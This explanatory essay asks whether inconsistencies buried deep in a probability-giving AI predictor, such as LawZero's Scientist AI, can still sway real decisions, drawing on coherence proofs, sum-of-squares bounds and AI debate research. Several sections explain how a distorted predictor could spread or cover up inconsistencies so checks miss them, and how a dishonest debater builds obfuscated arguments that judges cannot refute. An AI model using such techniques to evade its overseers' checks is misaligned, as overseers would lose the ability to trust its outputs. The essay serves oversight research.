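# Whether deeply buried inconsistencies can still steer decisions that matter

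## What a buried inconsistency is, and when it matters to a decision

Some AI systems answer a question with a probability instead of text. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system is given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. Software already acts on numbers like this. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes how a program may flag a claim, or pass a case to a human, when a model's probability crosses a set limit. Often nobody can check the number itself, because the event lies in the future or nobody knows the right answer. But an examiner can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. A single comparison reveals some errors, but finding others takes more work because someone has to compare dozens of answers. The question here is whether those errors may also be too remote to change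 anything a person does.

A *predictor* is a trained system that takes a question and a context and returns only a probability. A question together with its context is a *query*. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities that correct reasoning from the predictor's starting assumptions and data would give. It is the standard for an honest answer, though it can still be wrong about the world if the data are misleading. A *distortion* is a difference between the predictor's answer and the posterior. If the posterior for rain in Montreal is 0.30, an answer of 0.05 is a distortion even if the day turns out dry.

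### Answers that have to fit together

A set of answers is *coherent* if one probability distribution could have produced all of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from stock forecasts. They asked a language model, in separate sessions, how likely a share's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. The model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two ranges don't overlap and together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

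We can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the share did next. A gambler who treated the answers as prices could buy a bet on each narrow range, sell one on the wide range, and keep 0.0334 whatever happened. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that answers are coherent exactly when no such sure profit exists.

Beliefs can be coherent and still far from accurate. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A distortion can therefore create no inconsistency, and then no amount of cross-checking will find it.

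Linked queries can also test an answer that depends on something the question leaves unstated. Suppose a news report's source may be careful or careless, and a predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the source is careless. These answers imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 that the report is true. If the predictor answers 0.60 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven language models, with each query in a separate call so that no answer could influence another. The two most coherent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every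 model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the known truth (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong, though estimates that agree can also both be wrong.

These checks compare only a few answers at a time, which may be too few. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, orders checks by how many statements they compare at once: pairs, then triples, then larger sets. Each level catches everything the lower levels catch and sometimes more. The work stays manageable for any fixed set size, but checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of statements grows.

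A *buried inconsistency* is one that an examiner can find only by comparing many linked answers. Its *exposing chain* is the shortest series of linked queries whose answers together reveal it. The inconsistency in the stock forecasts has an exposing chain of three queries, so it is not buried.

### The Scientist AI design

The question arises concretely with the Scientist AI, a design from work led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would explain observations and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the fullest safety argument for it that July, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They analyze the design and do not test a trained system.

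The central component is a predictor, trained to minimise an objective that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. Training does not reward it for what happens after someone uses an answer. The predictor can respond directly, in one fast pass, or work through an *Explainer*, a second trained model that proposes intermediate statements bearing on the query, such as a sketch of a proof for a mathematical conjecture. The predictor itself assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over them, much as in the example of the careful source. Training penalises disagreement among the probabilities, so the design includes a version of Potash's test. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, allow the Explainer to produce misleading arguments, provided a neutral predictor judges them.

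The last part is a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how likely a designated harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two probabilities in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit, the system withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, and the system withholds the figure.

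The guardrail thus relies on the same predictor whose answers it screens. A distortion in the harm estimates weakens the check itself.

### The point at which an action changes

A *decision threshold* is the probability at which the person or program using an answer would switch to another action. Suppose a regulator approves a drug only if the predicted risk of serious injury is below 2%. A distortion that lowers the answer from 40% to 30% doesn't affect the decision, since the regulator rejects the drug either way. One that lowers it from 2.1% to 1.9% gets the drug approved, though the first distortion is fifty times as large in percentage points and about four times as large in log-odds. A distortion is *decision-relevant* if it moves an answer across a threshold, and its size alone doesn't determine whether it does.

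A margin gives the regulator some protection. If the predictor's answers lie within half a percentage point of the posterior, approving only drugs with a predicted risk below 1.5% rules out the mistake. Bengio and colleagues rely on such margins for threshold decisions, and the 2025 proposal also calls for a stricter limit where the estimate is uncertain. A margin protects the regulator only where the error bound holds. In the 2026 argument, it holds for most queries, weighted by how often they come up, but may fail for a few.

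Incoherent answers can affect decisions that depend on a threshold. Li and colleagues asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they took the probabilities from the first word of the reply, the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave both the statement and its negation a probability below one half in 196 of 480 pairs. A program that accepts whatever scores above one half would have rejected both. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, put both on the same side of one half in 32 pairs. These failures can directly affect decisions, but each can be found with only two queries.

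### Three distances

People who call a distortion deep or remote may mean any of three things. The first is its distance from the decision, measured by the number of inference steps between the false answer and the query the user acts on. The second is the length of the chain that exposes it. The third is its rarity, meaning how seldom anyone asks the distorted query.

An inconsistency can be close to a decision even when the chain that exposes it is long, as an invented case shows. Suppose twenty drugs differ in risk, with no ties. A predictor gives 0.97 to "drug 1 is riskier than drug 2", 0.97 to "drug 2 is riskier than drug 3", and so on through drug 20, and these nineteen answers match the posterior. A doctor choosing between drug 1 and drug 20 asks only whether drug 20 is riskier than drug 1. The predictor gives that 0.97 too, so the doctor prescribes drug 1.

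The twenty statements form a ring and cannot all be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 19. The nineteen honest answers already add up to 18.43, which leaves at most 0.57 for the last. The answer the doctor read is therefore too high by at least 0.40, and drug 1 may well be the most dangerous of the drugs. Any nineteen of the twenty answers are coherent, so an examiner limited to these comparisons needs a chain of all twenty queries to expose the false answer, even though the decision depends on it directly.

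An examiner could ask about other pairs. Comparing drug 1 with drug 11 splits the ring in two, but it can also shrink the visible gap. If the predictor's answers to "drug 1 is riskier than drug 3", "than drug 4" and so on fall in equal steps from 0.97 to 0.03, the ring breaks up into eighteen checks of three statements each, and each check is off by only 0.022. That is about the average gap that Potash measured in the two most coherent models, so an examiner could easily attribute it to noise.

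Rarity can occur without the other two. Suppose a predictor badly underestimates the danger of one unusual combination of medicines. A single follow-up question would expose the error, and a doctor who asks about the combination will act on the answer directly, putting the patient at risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, a predictor may remain overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

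### Two views of remoteness

On one view, a distortion far enough from a decision to escape checks is also too far away to do harm. Suppose the guardrail is checking an answer about a toxin, and the posterior probability that releasing it causes harm is 30%, but the predictor returns 1%. The Explainer proposes an intermediate statement, "the recipient can obtain the ingredients". The predictor gives this statement a probability of 50%, and puts the chance of harm at 60% if it is true and zero if it is false. Those answers imply a 30% chance of harm, which is inconsistent with the 1%. To remove the inconsistency, the predictor would have to distort one of those answers too, for example by cutting the 60% to 2%. That new falsehood would conflict with its answers about how poisonous the substance is, and repairing that conflict would create another one further away. Each repair adds to the *hiding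 cost*, which is the computation a predictor uses, or the training loss it incurs, to keep a distortion from being noticed.

Bengio and colleagues rely on the same mechanism, without mentioning distances, when they write that a false all-clear built from explicit steps "cannot be plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free". Fornasiere and colleagues similarly expect explicit reasoning to make hidden goals harder to conceal. If they are right, a distortion is easy to hide only where few other queries bear on it, and an answer with so few connections should seldom affect a decision. Bengio and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous predictor, assuming that serious harm requires many coordinated errors.

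The opposing view is that an inconsistency can be far from any check but close to a decision. In the toxin example, the repairs push the point where the answers stop fitting together further out, but the false 1% stays at the guardrail, which acts on it. The same holds for the doctor's question. Knowing that an error exists may not help much either. In research on AI debate, an *obfuscated argument* is one that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw with reasonable effort. Bengio and colleagues grant that localised deviations remain possible at a given level of training loss, but they argue that very few of these would combine to support the same harmful plan. That argument is strongest for harms that need a long plan, and much weaker for a single drug approval.

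Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to hide an inconsistency. In the case of the twenty drugs, spreading the fault over eighteen small checks means falsifying seventeen further answers, each of which may clash with other evidence, and this favours the first view. But if training penalises the square of each gap, spreading the fault this way cuts the total penalty for incoherence from 0.16 to about 0.009. If the penalty is proportional to the size of each gap, the total stays at 0.40 however thinly the fault is spread. The 2026 argument requires the training objective to reach its minimum only at the posterior, and both kinds of penalty are compatible with that.

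## Proofs about how an error travels along a chain of probabilities

An error in one answer can shrink, stay the same size or grow as it passes to another, depending on the links between them. For several kinds of link, mathematicians have proved how large the effect can be. Both views of remoteness rely on an assumption about how much of the error remains when it reaches a decision.

### Noisy links make an error fade

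Suppose people in a line pass along whether a bridge is open, and each retelling reverses the message with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If the first person says "open", the second says "open" with probability 0.9, the third with 0.82 and the fourth with 0.756. If the first person says "closed", those probabilities are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244. The gap between the two cases starts at 1 and falls to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so each retelling multiplies it by 0.8. After ten retellings the gap is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The last person then says "open" with probability about 0.55 if the first person said "open" and about 0.45 if the first person said "closed".

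The same arithmetic applies to any chain of statements in which each has probability e of disagreeing with the next. If one statement has probability p, the next has probability e + (1 − 2e)p, so each link multiplies a change in probability by 1 − 2e. Changing the probability at the far end of a chain of L links from 0 to 1 therefore changes the probability at the near end by (1 − 2e)^L. Smaller errors shrink in the same proportion. With e = 0.1, an error of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.03 after ten links. The table shows what share of an error remains.

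| Chance that a link fails (e) | After 1 link | After 10 links | After 50 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.817 | 0.364 |
| 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.00001 |

In strict deduction, e is zero and an error does not fade. A false premise in a mathematical proof does as much damage fifty lines later as it does on the next line. We can therefore infer little from the number of steps between a distortion and a decision until we also know how reliable the steps are.

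*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys the general theory. The ordinary data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The strong versions apply to noisy steps, each of which loses at least a fixed share of the remaining information. One measure of this loss is *Dobrushin's coefficient*, the largest difference that changing one variable's value can make to the probability of any outcome, or set of outcomes, of the next variable. For a link in the rumour, it is 1 − 2e, or 0.8. Multiplying the coefficients along a chain gives an upper limit on how much of an error gets through, however many values the variables can take.

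The theory also covers errors that enter at every step. Polyanskiy and Wu describe a 1998 result by Boyen and Koller about programs that track a changing situation and must approximate their probabilities after each observation. If each step adds an error of at most 0.01 and multiplies the inherited error by 0.8, then however many steps there are, the total can't exceed 0.01 + 0.008 + 0.0064 and so on, which adds up to 0.05.

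An error that fades along one route can still have a large effect if it travels along many routes at once. Suppose 101 separate lines of people, each with ten retellings, all start from the same person, and a newspaper prints what most of the last people say. Each line passes on only 0.11 of the difference, but the probability that the newspaper prints "open" is still about 0.86 if the first person said "open" and about 0.14 if not. Similarly, a distorted statement that feeds into a hundred arguments can affect a conclusion ten steps away along each of them. Polyanskiy and Wu's theorem for networks allows for this, since its limit on the surviving error rises as routes are added. This is less worrying if someone is checking the predictor, because they can look for the distortion in any of the statement's hundred consequences.

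Errors are also guaranteed to fade only if nobody learns anything new further along the chain. Suppose one switch has a probability of 0.001 of being on, and another has a probability of 0.999. Then we learn that both are in the same position. "Both on" and "both off" are now equally likely, so the second switch is on with probability 0.50. A predictor that had rounded the 0.001 down to zero would put that probability at zero, so an error of 0.1 percentage points would have grown to 50 points.

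### A ceiling on the effect of one wrong number

The switches are a version of an example in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011), a paper about *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct influences, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. Each number in a table is a *parameter*. Chan and Darwiche asked how far the answer to a query can move if one parameter is wrong.

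Changing one parameter of a true-or-false variable shifts the log-odds of any query by at most as much as it shifts the log-odds of the parameter. This limit holds for every network and any evidence, however many steps lie between the parameter and the query. There is no useful limit on the shift in percentage points, as the switches show.

Chan and Darwiche first show that when a parameter θ changes very slightly, the probability P of a query changes by at most P(1 − P) / [θ(1 − θ)] times as much. A small change in any probability p changes its log-odds by 1 / [p(1 − p)] times as much, so the factors cancel and the log-odds of the query change by no more than those of the parameter. Adding up the small changes extends this limit to large ones.

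If a parameter should be 0.02 but is 0.01, its odds are wrong by a factor of 2.02, or 0.70 in log-odds, and a query that should be 0.50 will come out between 0.33 and 0.67. If a parameter should be 0.01 but is 0.0001, the error is again about one percentage point, but the odds are wrong by a factor of 101, or 4.6 in log-odds. A query that should be 0.50 could then come out anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99.

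Ordinary cases can reach these limits. Suppose 1% of a factory's batches are contaminated, and a positive test result is 99 times as likely for a contaminated batch as for a clean one. After a positive test, the probability of contamination is 50%. A predictor that starts from 0.01% instead of 1% arrives at 0.98%. If the factory destroys any batch with an estimated risk above 5%, it will keep this one, despite the 50% chance that it is contaminated. If the true rate were 2% and the predictor started from 1%, its estimate would be 50% instead of 67%, and the factory would still destroy the batch.

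Training may not correct such errors equally well. Squared-error loss penalises an answer of 0.0001 where the posterior is 0.01 about as much as an answer of 0.50 where it is 0.51, whereas logarithmic loss penalises the first error about 180 times as much as the second. Small distortions are therefore most dangerous in tiny probabilities, and squared error is poor at detecting them there.

Most parameters have much less effect than the ceiling allows. In Chan and Darwiche's small network about a fire alarm, the probability that someone tampered with the alarm is 0.50 when people are reported to be leaving the building but there is no smoke. Raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this to 0.65, an equal shift in log-odds. But no change to any single number in the tables for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving can raise it to 0.65. In a second scenario, with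 smoke but no report, they wanted to raise the probability of fire from 0.25 to 0.50, a shift of 1.1 in log-odds. Tripling the initial probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03 would do it. Changing the probability that people leave when there is no alarm would also do it, but that probability would have to rise from 0.001 to 0.923, a shift of 9.4.

The ceiling gives a test for whether a distortion can change a decision. Suppose the posterior risk of serious injury is 10%, against the drug regulator's limit of 2%. The odds at 10% are 5.4 times the odds at 2%, so one wrong parameter can get the drug approved only if its own odds are off by at least that factor. A parameter of 0.50 would have to fall below 0.16, which a reviewer might well notice, but a parameter of 0.01 would only have to fall below 0.002. For a given shift in log-odds, answers near 0 or 1 also move less in percentage points than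 answers near 0.50. This helps explain why confident diagnoses stayed stable in experiments that added noise to medical networks.

The allowance has to be twice as large for the Scientist AI's guardrail, because one wrong parameter could push its estimates of harm with and without release in opposite directions.

The theorem's more serious limitation here is that it assumes the program calculates its answers correctly from the network. A predictor that responds in one fast pass may return a number that doesn't follow from its other answers, and then the theorem's ceiling on the error doesn't apply.

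### Small errors that add up

The ceiling also covers the error from only one wrong number. If several numbers are wrong, their ceilings add up, and sometimes the errors do too. An invented example shows how.

A box of vaccine travels to a clinic in 50 stages. It has a seal that breaks permanently if the box gets too warm. For each stage, the posterior probability that the seal breaks during that stage is 0.01. The seal can break only once, so these 50 events are mutually exclusive, and the probability that it is broken on arrival is their sum, 0.50. The clinic discards a box if this probability is above 0.80.

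Suppose the predictor answers 0.90 when the clinic asks whether the seal is broken, and the clinic discards a box it should have kept. If the predictor still gives 0.01 for each of the 50 stages, its answers are incoherent, because the stage answers imply 0.50. An examiner who can ask only these questions needs all 51 answers to show the incoherence. If the answer for one stage is missing, the other 50 answers are coherent, because the probability that the seal broke at that stage could be 0.41.

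But if the predictor gives 0.018 for each stage, the answers add up to exactly 0.90. They are now coherent but wrong, so no coherence test can find the error. A loss measured against the posterior does go up, however.

| | 0.01 for each stage, 0.90 on arrival | 0.018 for each stage, 0.90 on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence gap | 0.40 | 0 |
| Squared error against the posterior, all 51 answers | 0.1600 | 0.1632 |
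| Extra logarithmic loss, all 51 answers | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The last two rows show that hiding the inconsistency increases the original loss by 2% if training uses squared error and by 21% if it uses logarithmic loss. If training also adds a penalty equal to the square of the coherence gap, raising the 50 answers reduces that penalty by 0.16 and increases the accuracy penalty by only 0.0032, so training favours the cover-up over leaving the inconsistency in place. Correcting the 0.90 would be better still, since it brings both penalties to zero. If questions about single stages come up a hundred times as often in training as questions about arrival, the cover-up increases the accuracy penalty by 0.32. This is more than the 0.16 reduction, so training no longer favours the cover-up.

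This supports part of the first view of remoteness. A lie is harder to support when training often tests the statements that support it than when those statements are as rare as the lie itself.

Nobody can observe the posterior directly, so in practice the answers have to be compared with what happens. This is easy for the final answer. If the clinic opens ten boxes and finds five broken seals, a 0.90 probability of a broken seal is almost certainly wrong, because it would produce five or fewer broken seals less than twice in a thousand tries. Checking a single stage is slower, since telling 0.018 from 0.01 takes about 600 boxes. When the final outcome is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, at most the single stages can be checked.

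A second failure of the seal can't undo the first, but two mistakes in the rumour cancel out. With 50 independent links that each fail with probability 0.01, the two ends of the rumour disagree with probability 0.32, and that probability stays below 0.50 however long the chain gets. For the clinic's decision to change, the errors at the 50 stages also have to go in the same direction. If each were 0.008 too high or too low at random, the total would typically be off by about 0.06, and the clinic would keep the box.

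### Contradictions without a location

With the seal, anyone who knew the posterior could list the wrong answers. Sometimes the answers themselves show that something is wrong, but not where.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each vote yes or no. The statements "Ann and Ben voted differently", "Ben and Cleo voted differently" and "Cleo and Ann voted differently" can't all be true, though any two of them can. The same goes for any odd number of people around a table. If everyone voted differently from the next person, the votes would have to alternate, but with an odd number of people, the first and last would then have voted the same way, even though they sit next to each other.

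As with the ring of twenty drugs, the probabilities for 101 people can add up to at most 100. A predictor that gives each statement a probability of 0.995 exceeds that limit by 0.495, but lowering every answer by half a percentage point makes the whole set consistent. Nothing in the answers identifies any one of them as the source of the inconsistency.

If the predictor gives every statement a probability of 1, an examiner can locate a contradiction quickly. The examiner asks whether persons 1 and 51 voted the same way. Either answer, if certain, contradicts one half of the ring, and the examiner can then split that half again. Seven such questions reduce the ring of 101 to a contradiction among three answers. This method fails when the predictor answers with probabilities between 0 and 1, because it can spread the gap over both halves, as in the twenty-drug case.

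An examiner might instead use a method that checks many answers at once. *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) surveys one of the most general, the *sum-of-squares* method. It writes true as +1 and false as −1, so the product of two statements is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. The examiner asks for the average values of such products and checks that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, that the stated constraints hold, and that the average of a square is never negative. The *degree* is the largest number of factors allowed in a product. For n statements, the work grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of the degree, so only low degrees are practical.

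Answers that pass every check up to a given degree form a *pseudo-distribution*. Averages from a real probability distribution would pass the same checks, but there may be no real distribution that gives these answers. Barak and Steurer prove that, under a mild technical condition, for any set of constraints, either a proof of that degree shows that they contradict each other or a pseudo-distribution of that degree satisfies them all, but not both.

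*Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) illustrates this with a charlatan who claims to have three numbers, each +1 or −1, that add up to zero. This is impossible, since three odd numbers have an odd sum. But the charlatan answers only questions of degree 2, and can do so by saying that each number averages 0 and the product of any two averages −1/2. The square of the sum then averages 3 + 6 × (−1/2) = 0, as it would if the sum were always zero. Checks of degree 4 would show that the claim is false.

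Adding three probabilities is a quicker way to catch the charlatan, and it reveals an inconsistency that a more sophisticated method misses at degree 2. If the product of two votes of ±1 averages −1/2, the votes differ with probability 0.75. So the charlatan is claiming that Ann and Ben, Ben and Cleo, and Cleo and Ann each voted differently with probability 0.75. At most two of these pairs can differ at once, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2, but they add up to 2.25.

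### Random systems that pass every small check

The most striking results are about *3-XOR systems*. Each constraint in such a system concerns three statements and fixes whether an odd or an even number of them is true. Suppose someone draws the constraints at random, and there are many more constraints than statements. Then no way of assigning true and false satisfies much more than half of the constraints. (Half is always possible.)

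Even so, there are pseudo-distributions that satisfy every constraint. Dima Grigoriev proved this in 1999, and Grant Schoenebeck rediscovered it in 2008, according to *Sum of Squares Lower Bounds from Pairwise Independence* (2015). The checks still fail at a degree proportional to the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements doubles the degree an examiner needs, and the work soon becomes impossible. In Schoenebeck's version, which *Constant Factor Lasserre Integrality Gaps for Graph Partitioning Problems* (2012) restates, this happens for almost every large random system.

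Barak, in *SOS Lecture 3*, explains why by comparing two reasoners, one with unlimited computing power and one without. Both can combine constraints. For example, from x₇x₁₃x₂₂ = −1 and x₂₂x₄₄x₆₀ = +1 they can conclude that x₇x₁₃x₄₄x₆₀ = −1, because x₂₂ appears twice and cancels. If they combine the right constraints, every variable cancels and they are left with 1 = −1, which proves that the system has no solution.

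In a random system, however, two constraints rarely share a statement, so combining them usually gives a longer result. Everything cancels only after a very large number of constraints have been combined, and some of the intermediate results involve a large share of all the statements. The limited reasoner can only handle results up to a certain length, so it never reaches the contradiction or even derives two results that conflict. Barak builds the pseudo-distribution by treating whatever this reasoner can derive as certain and giving everything else a probability of one half.

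On this reading, a pseudo-distribution describes the beliefs of someone who can't work out all the consequences of what they know. *A different type of pseudo* (2015) points out that such a person could reasonably give a statement a probability of 60% even when the constraints on it have no solution.

Suppose engineers ask a predictor whether a design can meet several thousand requirements at once, and the requirements form a system of this kind. The predictor outputs yes, and gives each requirement a probability of 1 and each underlying statement a probability of 0.50. Any small group of these answers could come from a real probability distribution, but the yes is wrong because any design will fail almost half of the requirements. The engineers act directly on this false answer, so the inconsistency is at distance zero from the decision, yet sum-of-squares checks would need an enormous degree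 to find it. This is the clearest proof that an inconsistency can be close to a decision even when it is far from a check.

The proof covers only one kind of check, though. Gaussian elimination, the method students learn for solving simultaneous equations, exposes the contradiction quickly. It uses one equation to remove a variable from all the others, then repeats this with the next variable, however long the equations get, until it arrives at 1 = −1 (or 0 = 1, in the usual notation). For a thousand statements, this takes at most about a billion simple steps per thousand equations, which is little work for a computer. The sum-of-squares method can't exploit the special structure of these equations, but it isn't weak in general. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) describes how much ordinary probabilistic reasoning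 it captures even at degree 4. How deeply an inconsistency is buried therefore depends on which checks the examiner uses.

Gaussian elimination works only if every equation is exact. If 1% of the constraints may be wrong, finding a contradiction proves very little, because a system that is 99% satisfiable will usually contain contradictions too. As Barak notes, Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that it is NP-hard to tell systems in which almost all constraints can hold together from systems in which barely more than half can. A predictor that gives each requirement a probability of 0.99 instead of 1 would therefore make the engineers' task much harder.

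How much this matters for real predictors is uncertain. Håstad's result is about the worst case, and the 3-XOR results are about random constraints. Facts about medicines or bridges are not random, and they have many more connections than the constraints in a sparse random system, which gives an examiner more short routes to a contradiction. The proofs show that small checks can't guarantee anything on their own, but they don't show that training tends to produce predictors of this kind.

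### Testing coherence in general

If an examiner wanted one method to catch every incoherent set of answers, it would have to detect conflicts like this one from *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019). A doctor believes that a disease occurs only in people with at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients with the disease. These can't both be true, because the belief implies an average of at least 2 of the genes per patient, while the data imply an average of 1.8.

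In Finger's version this involves six probabilities: 0.6 for each gene, and 1 for each statement that a patient has at least one of a given pair. If we drop any one of the six, the other five are coherent.

With three genes, a shortcut is easy to see, but the general problem is NP-complete. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that it remains NP-complete even if each statement involves at most two basic facts. The difficulty comes from the probabilities, since statements that simple are easy to check when every probability is 1.

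The proof is easiest to follow as a problem about exam timetables. A school has three time slots, and some pairs of exams can't share a slot because a student is taking both. A predictor gives each exam a probability of 1/3 of being in each slot. It assigns probability 0 to any exam being in two slots and to any conflicting exams sharing a slot. These probabilities are coherent only if a timetable without conflicts exists, even though they look sensible and the symmetry between slots makes it hard to think of better ones. Deciding whether such a timetable exists is a classic NP-complete problem, so a fast, general test for coherence could be used to solve it quickly.

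Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found an easier case, in which a computer can test coherence in a reasonable time: each statement involves at most two facts, and the connections among the facts form no loops. The connections among the ring of voters do form a loop, as do those among the exams in any timetable that is hard to fill. An examiner who wants to find buried inconsistencies should therefore look for sets of questions whose connections form loops.

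Confirming that a predictor's answers are coherent is easier if the predictor supplies evidence. For any coherent set of m probabilities, there is a list of at most m + 1 scenarios, each with its own probability, that produces all of them. For the exams, one valid timetable is enough to build the list, because rotating its slots gives two more, and each of the three gets a probability of 1/3. Developers could require a predictor to supply such a list with its answers, and an examiner could then confirm coherence by simple addition. However, the vaccine predictor would pass this check with a list of 51 scenarios, one for each stage at which the seal might break and one in which it stays intact, and the clinic would still throw away the box.

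## Proofs about the cost of finding an error, and how much hangs on it

An examiner usually needs to know whether the claims behind one important conclusion are true, and rarely whether all of a predictor's answers are coherent. Researchers have studied this narrower problem under the name *AI debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and they break the question into smaller ones until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. Researchers originally hoped that the honest side could always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument.

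### Flaws that nobody could locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested this hope with human debaters and judges on physics questions. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they depended on the debaters. A dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side could find.

To build such an argument, the dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and has to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these claims the same way. After many rounds, either the claim under discussion is true or the debater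 has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Formal logic gives a simple example. Suppose F is false, and nobody knows whether A is true. The debater claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F". If A is false, the false claim is "A", because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. The debater can repeat this with more statements like A, doubling the number of claims each time while keeping exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest opponent can say only that each has a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

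Barnes and Christiano also use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows the number isn't prime. But suppose a dishonest debater says it is, divides the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no prime factor. (Barnes and Christiano use only two ranges.) Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false, because the smaller factor lies in one of the ranges. An opponent who could always spot the false claim could repeat the process with ever smaller ranges and factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

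The quick test is enough to refute this conclusion, though, even if nobody finds the false claim. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the test would be much easier to find than a prime factor, so the failure to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. They saw no comparable way to expose the physics arguments.

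A judge who distrusts any long argument in which every step has to hold will also distrust many honest arguments, because they often have that form. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of sub-claims for some correct answers, and a tree less than half filled in already had about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them hold. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because all the steps of the honest argument and almost all the steps of the dishonest one will pass.

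They concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough that it takes many to make it fail. In their view, many important decisions have neither kind of argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to expose the dishonest debater. The opponent multiplies two primes, shows the product to a fresh copy of the debater, and asks which ranges contain a factor. The opponent already knows the answer, so it can recognize a false one. This works only for problems that someone can produce together with their solutions. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, producing a puzzle with its solution is as hard as solving one.

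### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) make the opponent's task easier in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They first released this protocol in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

One debater, Alice, gives an answer and splits it into sub-claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination, but doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They split that sub-claim the same way and continue until they reach a claim that a human judges directly. Along the way, Alice scores points if she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates will conflict with the probability he gave one level up, which gives Bob a reason to stay coherent.

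Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all 99 of its sub-claims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each sub-claim a probability of 98/99, or about 0.99, and the conclusion a probability of zero. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only about 0.01 and she gains almost nothing.

Suppose all 99 sub-claims are true and Alice is honest. Bob can still give exactly the same answers, as if one unknown sub-claim were false. He then denies a true conclusion, and again no single estimate is off by more than about 0.01. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, and it rejects Alice's argument in both.

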